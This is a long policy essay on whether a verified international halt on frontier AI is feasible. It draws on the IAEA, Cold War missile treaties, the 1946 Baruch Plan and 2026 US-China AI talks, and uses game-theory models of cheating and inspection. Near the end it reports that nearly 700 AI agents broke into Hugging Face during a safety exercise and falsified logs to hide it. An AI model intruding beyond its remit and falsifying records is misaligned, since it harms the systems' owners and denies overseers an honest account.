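Baker's second preparation, an early and limited inspection system, doesn't exist either. The closest thing may be the channel for reporting AI incidents that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026, along with a regular dialogue. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) compares the channel to the 1963 US-Soviet hotline and notes that the two governments share no definition of an AI incident. The channel won't let either government verify anything, but it could give officials practice in exchanging sensitive information.

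### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues argued that superintelligence projects would eventually need something like the IAEA. The agency they described would inspect systems and require audits above a threshold of capability or computing power. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as an example to follow. Both men lead companies that such an agency would inspect, and neither was proposing a halt.

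Altman and his colleagues wanted an agency like the IAEA that could restrict how companies release their models, but the IAEA itself has less power than that. Its inspectors check countries' accounts of their nuclear material and report what they find, and governments decide how to respond. The agency doesn't license reactors or decide who may build them.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the comparison altogether. It argues that the IAEA's approach depends on a scarce input and that AI has no real equivalent. Whether that is true depends on how widely chips and expertise have spread. It also argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and even a crude one changes its position in the world, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. If so, nobody can set a significant quantity for AI, because no particular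 amount of training turns a harmless model into a weapon.

This is a good argument against applying safeguards to AI in general, but it is weaker against a halt intended to prevent superintelligence. *AI Frontiers* concedes that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage in a single step, though it considers the idea ambiguous and unproven. It prefers models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for air travel. However, airlines and governments mostly want to follow those standards, while a halt would have to bind companies that wanted to continue.

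Another AI Frontiers essay argues that the United States and China don't need futuristic technology for a slowdown, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would avoid waiting years for new chips, and auditors might learn more about a project's purpose by talking to staff than by reading a log. Auditing would work less well for a secret government project, since auditors would first have to know it existed.

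On 21 September 2026, the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the UN. The Tribune counts 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Union. The signatories want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them, and governments to share reports of serious safety incidents.

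They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). According to The Tribune, the IAEA is the model for this body. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that the leaders urged binding safety measures, but their statement is not binding. It sets no thresholds and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) explains.

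Inspectors can estimate a training run's total FLOP before it begins, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. An agency that called states together when a model crossed a capability threshold would therefore be acting after the fact. The IAEA, by contrast, sets its timeliness goals so that governments hear about missing material before it becomes a bomb. A halt would need at least one threshold that inspectors could check in advance, such as a limit on the size of a training run.

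The United States, China, Britain and France have not signed. President Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Without the two leading countries, such an agency would mostly inspect places where nobody is training frontier models.

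The IAEA's history offers little guidance on inspecting the most powerful states, because the five recognised nuclear powers have never had to accept its safeguards. They volunteered some of their civilian plants, mainly to reassure countries such as Japan that inspections would not put those countries' nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Washington and Moscow eventually allowed inspections of their nuclear arsenals under treaties with each other, and each sent its own inspectors.

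## How the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union had been limiting their long-range weapons for 16 years when American inspectors first entered Soviet missile sites in 1988. Until then, neither country let the other's inspectors in, so they limited things that each side could see from orbit. This explains much of what their treaties did and failed to do.

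| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Missile silos and submarine launch tubes, for five years | Satellites and other remote intelligence |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences: two sites each, later one | Satellites and other remote intelligence |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km: none allowed | Exchanged data, inspections, monitors at one factory in each country |
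| START I, 1991 | 1,600 missiles and bombers, with 6,000 warheads | Exchanged data, inspections, factory monitors, flight-test recordings |
| New START, 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with 1,550 warheads | Exchanged data, up to 18 inspections a year |

### Why negotiators counted launchers

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences, with inspectors to check compliance. Moscow rejected the inspectors. American officials privately disliked the idea of inspections too, partly because Soviet visitors might learn how American warheads got past defences. In 1972 the two governments signed a fairly similar deal without inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the change to spy satellites.

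Coe and Vaynman recount that the negotiators limited launchers instead of missiles because American satellites could reliably photograph launchers but not missiles. A silo is a large hole in the ground that takes months to build and can't move, whereas a missile can sit under a roof, and a warhead is about as tall as a person and fits in any bunker. Counting launchers also made military sense, because nobody can fire a stored warhead until a crew has mounted it on a missile.

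Under the Interim Agreement, neither side could start building fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. This left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 launchers and the United States with 1,054. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide launchers from them, and a joint commission dealt with complaints. Satellite pictures did not settle every dispute. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* includes some new silos, apparently built for launch control, in its list of alleged Soviet violations.

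The ABM Treaty came from the same negotiations. Each government wanted to be sure it could retaliate after an attack, and if neither could shoot down many missiles, neither needed to keep building more to get through the other's defences. Missile defences depend on enormous radars, which satellites can see. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

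### More warheads on the same launchers

SALT I froze the number of launchers but let both sides modernise the missiles in them. Engineers had recently learned to fit several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. By the late 1970s the United States had put three warheads on each of 550 land-based missiles and about ten on each of 496 submarine missiles, for a total of some 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers.

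In 1972 the United States had roughly 5,700 long-range warheads and the Soviet Union 2,500. By 1990 each had more than 10,000.

Negotiators knew about the problem, but satellite images can't show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. In 1974 the two leaders agreed on a framework of 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). At ten warheads apiece, 1,320 missiles would carry 13,200, a very high ceiling. A year later, a draft treaty held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library still listed verification of multiple-warhead missiles as unresolved.

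SALT II, signed in 1979, counted every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if either side had ever flight-tested that type with them. Radar could observe the tests, so nobody had to look inside a silo. The treaty never took effect because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both sides observed its main limits until 1986, according to *SALT Treaties*.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

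The INF Treaty covered smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which crews could move at night without satellites seeing them. The United States therefore asked for the right to inspect any missile-related site at any time. American officials then considered that Soviet inspectors with the same right might visit plants that made stealth aircraft or advanced radar. Some called the proposal "Fruit Loops" because Soviet inspectors could even have demanded entry to the Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections.

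One Soviet factory was particularly difficult to monitor because it made the SS-25, a legal long-range missile whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. Inspectors had to tell the two apart without learning much about the SS-25. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage through the canister as each missile left the plant. The Pentagon had asked for ideas in late 1983, just after the first round of talks broke down, so much of the technical work was done before an agreement became politically possible. The Soviets later complained that the scanner's images covered several centimetres more than the parties had agreed.

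The Soviet leadership also changed its mind about inspections. In August 1986 General Akhromeev, head of the General Staff, warned the Politburo that foreigners inspecting Soviet forces in Europe would "see all that shame", meaning the forces' poor condition. The political leaders outvoted him. They had come to think that the military was mostly hiding its own incompetence.

By June 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

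### How START I and New START counted warheads

START I limited warheads, but inspectors still did not count most of them directly. The treaty assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads. It required the types to look different so that satellites and inspectors could identify them, and it required both sides to share recordings of their flight tests. However, Baker notes that either side could suspend almost the entire inspection system while it dispersed its nuclear forces to protect them from attack.

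Under New START, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the host country could keep covered. The negotiators dropped permanent factory monitors because they had been expensive and not very useful. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. For almost six years, the parties relied on their own intelligence and on exchanged data, which Russia stopped sharing in 2023.

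None of these treaties limited warheads in storage, which by the 2020s made up about half of the American military stockpile. A government could hide stored warheads in any bunker. To confirm that an object is a real warhead, inspectors would need to measure its radiation, and detailed measurements can reveal its design.

### How much the treaties caused

The world's nuclear stockpile peaked at around 70,000 warheads in 1986 and is now about 12,000. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) credits SALT I with setting the stage for the first reductions. This effect is hard to show because the stockpile grew for another 14 years after SALT I.

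The timing of the later cuts suggests that the treaties weren't the main cause. The American stockpile fell from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to 11,000 in 1994, and START I did not enter into force until December 1994. Much of the fall came from matching announcements in 1991, in which Presidents Bush and Gorbachev withdrew most short-range weapons without a treaty or inspectors. With the Soviet Union collapsing, the United States needed far fewer weapons and Russia couldn't afford the ones it had. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) describes how many people who had campaigned for binding treaties decided in the 1990s that voluntary measures would reduce the danger faster.

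The American stockpile roughly halved again between 2003 and 2008. The only new treaty in that period, the Moscow Treaty of 2002, limited just deployed warheads and had no verification of its own. American intelligence agencies expected Russia to comply anyway because of the cost of keeping a larger arsenal.

The treaties had some effects of their own. Without a promise that the other would do the same, neither government would probably have scrapped its newest intermediate-range missiles in 1988. The ABM Treaty helped keep both countries from building nationwide defences for 30 years. START I gave each side reliable information about the other's forces, which probably made further cuts feel safer. Wolfsthal, a former White House arms control official, claims only that such pacts "arguably" kept the arms race from getting worse. That seems about right for the 1970s, though nobody can know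 how many missiles the two sides would otherwise have built.

The treaties signed during the years of greatest hostility are the most relevant to a halt on AI. They mostly limited the number of weapons, while the weapons themselves improved. The deep cuts came after the rivalry had eased.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their arms, even though arms races are expensive and two rivals could save money by agreeing on the military balance they would have reached anyway. The usual explanation is fear of cheating. Since a government can prove that it isn't cheating by letting the other side inspect, they ask why governments refuse inspections.

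Their answer is that inspections also expose weaknesses. For example, a visit to confirm that a base has no banned missiles also shows the inspectors how to attack it. Monitoring must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal.

Their model makes the first requirement precise. Suppose a government tries to arm in secret. In any period its effort succeeds with probability λ, and if it fails, the other side detects the attempt with probability τ. The effort costs k. Success is worth G more than being punished, and S is the value of the deal that the two sides would lose if it collapsed. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the government will comply if:

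(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the cheat's expected loss, because the deal ends if the effort succeeds or is detected. The right side is its expected gain. With illustrative values of λ = 0.02, k = 0.1, S = 5 and G = 50, monitors must detect at least 16 percent of failed attempts in each period. Monitoring has to be closer when the forbidden weapon is more decisive. If G doubles to 100, monitors must detect at least 37 percent.

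Each side will also accept only so much monitoring, because inspections can reveal other militarily useful information. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than that, the two sides can't reach an agreement. But if inspections revealed only whether a side was cheating, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat, by adding inspections until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

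Cases outside the Cold War give the theory some support. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could see under construction, but not aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how weak it was. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had given up its banned weapons. Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

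The theory is harder to test than these cases make it seem. The SS-20 was the same missile in 1987 as in 1983, but the inspection plan and the leadership in Moscow had changed. If a new leader can decide that inspections are harmless, the outcome depends partly on domestic politics. The evidence from negotiations is also imperfect, since the United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, expecting the Soviets to refuse.

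### What inspectors could learn in a data centre

Inspectors checking for forbidden AI training could come across a model's weights, the code used to train it, customers' data and military work on the same chips. A halt would make the weights and code more valuable. If nobody could legally train a better model, the best existing ones would keep their lead for years, and stealing their weights would be the easiest way to catch up. The training code would be useful to any government planning to break the agreement.

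Coe and Vaynman list conditions that make the trade-off worse, and AI meets several of them. Training resembles permitted civilian activity, and a violation could matter enormously, so monitoring would have to be close. They argue that limiting an advanced country to a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than limiting it to zero, because a few extra weapons would make less difference. If advocates of a halt are right about superintelligence, a halt is more like the limit of zero.

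The political asymmetry of the Cold War would probably return as well. The Soviet Union was more closed than the United States, so it had more to hide and the United States had more to gain from inspections. China is also more closed than the United States, so Beijing would have similar reasons to resist inspections.

Some conditions for inspection are better than they were for missiles. Private companies own most of the large American data centres, and inspecting a commercial site usually exposes fewer military secrets than inspecting a base. An agreement could cover commercial sites and exempt military ones, much as the 2015 Iran deal provided for close monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of military bases. But this exemption would seriously weaken a halt, because a government that wanted to cheat would use its military sites.

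The INF scanner suggests a better approach, which is to build equipment that checks one fact and records nothing else. An AI equivalent would report whether a group of chips had taken part in a large training run, without copying the weights. The If Anyone Builds It draft also proposes limiting the speed of connections between chips, because training a large model across many chips requires much faster connections than most permitted uses. Like the START I rule that different missiles had to look different, this limit would change the inspected object so that inspectors need to see less of it.

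Scanning missiles was easier than monitoring AI training would be, however, because the scanner measured a solid object whose dimensions nobody could change on the way out of the gate. An operator can rewrite software to make forbidden training look like something permitted, and the designers of an AI monitor would have to anticipate that.

An international agency could also act as a go-between, telling each government only whether the other had complied. Coe and Vaynman think this could avoid the trade-off in principle. But both governments would have to trust the agency to report violations and keep out spies, and Iraq's experience would give them reason to doubt that it would.

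### Whether the missile treaties resemble a halt

In the missile treaties, unlike in the NPT, the two leading powers limited themselves, but they gave up less than it would appear from the numbers. In 1972 the White House defended SALT I by pointing out that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, and *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) concedes that the Soviets may not have intended to either. The ABM Treaty restricted defences that were expensive and unlikely to stop a large attack. The United States shut down its only missile defence site in 1976, months after it opened. Under START I, both sides could retire their older missiles while keeping newer ones.

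Weapons research continued throughout, much as AI developers could keep improving their models under a cap on the number of data centres.

The ABM Treaty is a partial exception. It prohibited developing and testing missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, though laboratory research remained legal. In 1985 the Reagan administration, which wanted to build defences in space, claimed that the treaty allowed far more testing than previous governments had thought. The United States withdrew in 2002 to develop defences that the treaty prohibited. The ban on development lasted for decades, but it came under strain once one side thought the technology might work.

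Advocates can reply that the INF Treaty did much more than cap old equipment. The American Pershing II had been in service for only four years when the treaty was signed, and the SS-20 was also modern. The two governments destroyed every missile in the class, stopped making and testing new ones, and let foreign monitors stand at their factory gates. This is the strongest example in the missile record. It shows that rivals who distrust each other can still accept inspections of their military industries.

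Even so, both countries gave up only a narrow class of weapons. They could remove the nuclear warheads before destroying the missiles, and they kept the fissile material. They could still hit the same targets with intercontinental missiles or missiles launched from submarines or aircraft. A halt on frontier AI would leave developers no comparable substitute, because it would stop the whole line of development.

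Enforcing the ban was also easier because a military can't rely on a missile it has never flown, and radar can track flight tests. A developer tests an AI model indoors, on the same computers that trained it.

The bargain may apply to AI better than the inspections do. The SS-20 threatened western Europe, and Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II could hit Moscow with almost no warning. Each government gave up its own missiles to get rid of the other's. Washington and Beijing could make the same kind of trade over superintelligence, but only if each feared the other's project more than it valued its own.

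## Whether rivals can agree to stop early in a race

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles, each had already built thousands of nuclear weapons. A halt on frontier AI would have to come much earlier, before anyone has built superintelligence. Governments seriously tried to stop the nuclear race that early only once, in 1946, when the United States had about nine bombs and no other country had any.

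### The plans of 1946

Scientists had worried about an arms race since before the first test. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his concerns to Churchill in May 1944 and to Roosevelt that August. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on controlling atomic energy. The American government needed a policy to present there, so it asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, to write one. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer led the consultants who drafted it.

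The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 rejected a ban policed only by inspectors. Because nuclear technology is dual use, inspectors would always have to guess what a plant's owners intended. It proposed an international authority that would own the uranium and run every dangerous plant itself, leaving countries only the safe work, such as research with small reactors. A government opening its own uranium mine would then be a clear warning sign. The authority would spread its plants among countries so that none could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil.

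President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the policy at the UN, and Baruch made it tougher. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it. He presented the Baruch Plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with a plan of his own.

The main dispute was whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Baruch wanted controls introduced in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were in place. Gromyko wanted a treaty that banned nuclear weapons and required countries to destroy existing ones within three months. Under his plan, governments would work out separately how to supervise the ban, and the veto would stay.

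Either plan would have left one side exposed. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and given up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under the Gromyko Plan, the United States would have given up its advantage with no reliable way to check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb in secret, which it was. The Americans exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks.

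At the end of December the commission voted ten to none for a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, so the vote changed nothing. Negotiations continued until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to the forum essay *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

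### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the Baruch Plan overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. The American and Soviet governments expected different things from an agreement, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946, about when Baruch presented the plan, the American administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control. Zaidi and Dafoe also find that support for radical schemes can be wide but "tenuous and fleeting".

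They warn against drawing too much from the outcome, since this is a single case and one large shock could have changed the result. That caution is somewhat in tension with their claim that the failure was overdetermined. Their evidence is also mostly American, because historians have written less about Soviet decisions.

Others have offered narrower explanations. A study by Boudreaux and colleagues, cited in the review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), concludes that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. If sovereignty was the obstacle, even an equal plan would have failed. The dominance explanation seems better, because the Soviet Union accepted limits, and eventually inspectors,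 once it had its own arsenal.

A halt on AI would avoid part of the 1946 dispute over the Baruch Plan. Nobody has superintelligence, so no government would have to trust another to destroy it. But the United States would keep better models and more chips, so China might see a halt much as Stalin saw the plan, as a way to preserve an American lead.

Advocates can also take some encouragement from the episode. Ideas that would normally have looked naive became official American policy within a year of Hiroshima, and influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving up its monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe point out, however, that the world had just seen the bomb destroy two cities, while people may have to regulate AI before it has done any comparable harm.

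### The parity objection

Critics of AI arms control see the failure to agree on nuclear controls in 1946 as part of a pattern. Chris McGuire worked on Russian arms control at the State Department and later led US–China AI policy in the Biden White House. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, he claims that rivals have limited strategic technologies only when they were roughly equal or one had decided it couldn't win. Otherwise, he argues, the leader won't give up its lead, and the country behind won't agree to stay second while it still hopes to catch up. McGuire puts American AI companies six months to a year ahead of Chinese ones, which is close enough for China to believe it can overtake them.

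Much of the nuclear record fits. SALT II, START I and New START set the same ceilings for both sides. SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more missiles but left the United States free to exploit its lead in warheads. McGuire's main example of a losing side settling is the INF Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. The treaty also did not cover the sea- and air-launched missiles in which the Americans led. By then Gorbachev had concluded that his country could not afford to continue the race. China's position fits as well. Haynes (2018) describes how its leaders have said that their arsenal is far smaller than those of the superpowers and that the superpowers must cut first.

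McGuire's claim about parity is weaker if "parity" has to be defined loosely to fit the cases. In 1972 the United States had more than twice as many long-range warheads as the Soviet Union, so the two were equal only if the Soviet Union's larger number of missiles compensated for that. In 1963 the United States had roughly 28,000 nuclear warheads of all kinds and the Soviet Union about 4,000. McGuire counts the Partial Test Ban Treaty as a treaty between equals because its rules were the same for both sides and both had already tested a great deal. But the treaty allowed only underground tests, which hampered the Soviet Union much more because it had barely begun testing underground.

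Japan also accepted second place in writing when it signed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Japan could not have outbuilt the Americans, and in return it got a promise that they and the British would not fortify most of their bases in the western Pacific. Its navy resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving. But Japan was a rising power and the deal held for well over a decade, which makes it harder for McGuire to treat this as another case of a losing side settling.

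According to *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, there is no clear case of great powers limiting work on an important military technology without a substitute at hand. For the 1963 treaty the substitute was underground testing, and for the 1987 treaty it was other kinds of missile. The availability of substitutes explains these treaties better than parity does. It also makes a halt on AI look less likely, because the United States and China might reach parity in AI, but neither would have a substitute for superintelligence.

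The critics disagree about who would benefit from a halt. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, agrees with McGuire that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, claim that Beijing strongly prefers arms control on AI because the United States would obey the rules while China ignored them and caught up.

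The two fears can't both come true under the same agreement. A halt that inspectors can verify freezes the American lead, which gives China a reason to refuse. Without verification, a country that cheats could close the gap, which gives the United States a reason to refuse. Better verification therefore addresses Dodge and Hochberg's concern but makes McGuire's problem worse, unless China gets something else in return, as Japan did in 1922.

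### Bargaining from a lead

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, told CNBC on 14 May 2026 that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). Speaking during a summit in Beijing, he doubted that the same discussions would be happening if China were that far ahead. In the same interview he called keeping the lead "of utmost importance", according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*.

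Bessent has kept to this position. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). These remarks are good evidence that Washington wants to talk from a position of strength, but not that it plans to trade the lead for a halt, since Bessent has not named a margin at which the United States would accept limits on its own companies.

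That second step comes from people outside the administration. Before the May summit, McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* recommended tightening export controls on chips until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24. He thought the controls would be effective because he expected Chinese firms to produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. He argued that China would then have little leverage, but would want limits on American AI and would fear being caught if it cheated. He considered this better than letting China catch up and hoping it behaves, or waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. The administration has not followed this advice consistently. During the summit, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's second most powerful chip.

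The events of 1946 suggest that this strategy could fail. The United States then had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, the largest lead possible, and the Soviet Union responded by working faster. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb, but they needed only four. McGuire could reply that the Soviet Union refused to settle because it believed it could catch up, and that a lead in AI has to look permanent to have the effect he wants. But it is hard to make a lead look permanent when stolen weights or distillation could narrow it, and a rival that felt it was losing might take more risks with safety.

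### If superintelligence endangers its builder

Advocates of a halt answer the parity objection differently. Scher argues that a superintelligence nobody can control would kill its makers too. If that is right, a country doesn't gain by winning the race or cheating on an agreement, so it matters much less who is ahead.

A small model shows what this argument needs. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a halt is in force and is worth 0 to a government. The government could break it and build superintelligence. If it keeps control, it wins a prize worth 10. If it loses control, everyone suffers a catastrophe worth −100. When the government puts the probability of catastrophe at p, breaking the halt is worth on average:

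10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

This is negative when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9 percent, so the government then prefers to keep the halt even if it is certain that nobody would catch it cheating. At lower values of p, it prefers to cheat.

The threshold rises with the value of winning. If winning is worth W, the government keeps the halt when p is greater than W / (W + 100).

| Value of winning | Value of catastrophe | Risk above which a government keeps the halt |
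|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 1% |
| 10 | −100 | 9% |
| 50 | −100 | 33% |
| 100 | −100 | 50% |
| 400 | −100 | 80% |

A government's incentive to keep a halt depends on how large it believes the risk is, not on the actual risk. With a prize of 10, a government that believes the risk is 20 percent would expect to lose 12 by breaking the halt, while one that believes it is 5 percent would expect to gain 4.5. Only the first would keep the halt out of self-interest, so a halt between them would depend on monitoring and punishment.

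How much winning the race is worth is also a matter of opinion. Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, The Epoch Times). SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI in general. A leader could believe that building AI carries a substantial risk of catastrophe and still want to build it, if they thought losing the race would be almost as bad.

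There is a further difficulty, which is that the halt might be failing anyway. Keep the prize at 10 and suppose both governments put the risk at 20 percent if one of them builds superintelligence. Suppose also that it rises to 30 percent if both race, because they hurry, that each would be equally likely to win, and that seeing the other side win costs 50. The average results for one government are then:

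| | Rival keeps the halt | Rival breaks the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Government keeps the halt | 0 | −60 |
| Government breaks the halt | −12 | −44 |

A government should keep the halt if its rival does and race if its rival breaks it, even though it believes that racing makes catastrophe more likely. With these numbers, it should keep the halt as long as it thinks its rival has less than about a 43 percent chance of breaking it.

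The claim that no state gains by cheating is true only for governments that think the risk is high and expect others to comply. This still helps advocates of a halt, because two governments that both feared superintelligence could accept imperfect verification. Neither would want to cheat unless it thought the other probably would. With more ordinary weapons, a government may be tempted to cheat even when it is sure that its rival is complying.

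The bomb was different because it endangered its builder mainly through retaliation. Between 1945 and 1949 nobody could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so for the United States the risk in the model was close to zero, and it grew with the Soviet arsenal. This may be why so much nuclear arms control came after both sides had large forces. By then each government could see that using its weapons would probably destroy its own country, without having to accept any theory about how the weapons might behave.

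If advocates of a halt are right, superintelligence would be dangerous from the first system, and rivals would share an interest in stopping even without parity. But a government would have to believe in the danger before seeing it. The closest nuclear parallel is from 1942, when physicists on the American bomb project considered whether an explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not, and continued. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, so governments can look at the same evidence and reach very different estimates of the risk.

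### Where US–China talks stand

The two governments held one formal dialogue on AI safety under President Biden, in 2024. By McGuire's account, Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

In 2026 Trump and Xi returned to the subject. At the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from criminals and terrorists. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* that Washington was willing to discuss shared risks in talks that weekend. Trump and Xi met at the White House later that month and agreed on a regular dialogue and on the channel for reporting AI incidents.

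*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) compares the official accounts of that meeting. The American account includes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a promise of another exchange by November. According to the Chinese account, the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI", and AI must stay under human control.

Lonergan, writing for War on the Rocks, argues that none of this is arms control, because the dialogue and the channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance between them, and they have no verification or enforcement. She calls them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of an accidental war. The model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. They used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973,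 and President Obama used a later version in 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. Such measures are easy to abandon, as Russia showed in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European agreement. Lonergan is cautiously optimistic about a US–Chinese version, since the Cold War rivals managed to agree on such measures.

The incident channel still needs a good deal of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in October that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. One likely trigger for such a notice is an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into computers in the other country. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models had already broken into the American AI platform Hugging Face during a safety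 exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs.

Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the US and China to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development, though it expected no treaty. A commentary in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises McGuire for treating the talks as a negotiation over limits, which it says they are not.

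On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

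The Shenzhen understanding covers how armies use AI but not its development. Frudd reports that Trump said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. In the same week Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead." Trump has also described AI as "almost completely good". In the model's terms, he appears to see a large prize and a small risk. Opinion elsewhere in Washington and in the industry is less settled. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned publicly about losing control of superintelligence, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded by calling for a pause and a ban.

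Advocates can still see these steps as a start. The Shenzhen understanding resembles the promises about military uses in the first of Scher and colleagues' six stages, and the incident channel resembles part of the second. The hotline also preceded the Partial Test Ban Treaty, by about two months. But by 1963 the superpowers had been negotiating a test ban for five years, whereas Washington and Beijing have not begun to negotiate any limit on AI development. Nor have they agreed to notify each other of large training runs, which Scher and colleagues would require well before any cap.

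## The objection that AI has no visible weapon

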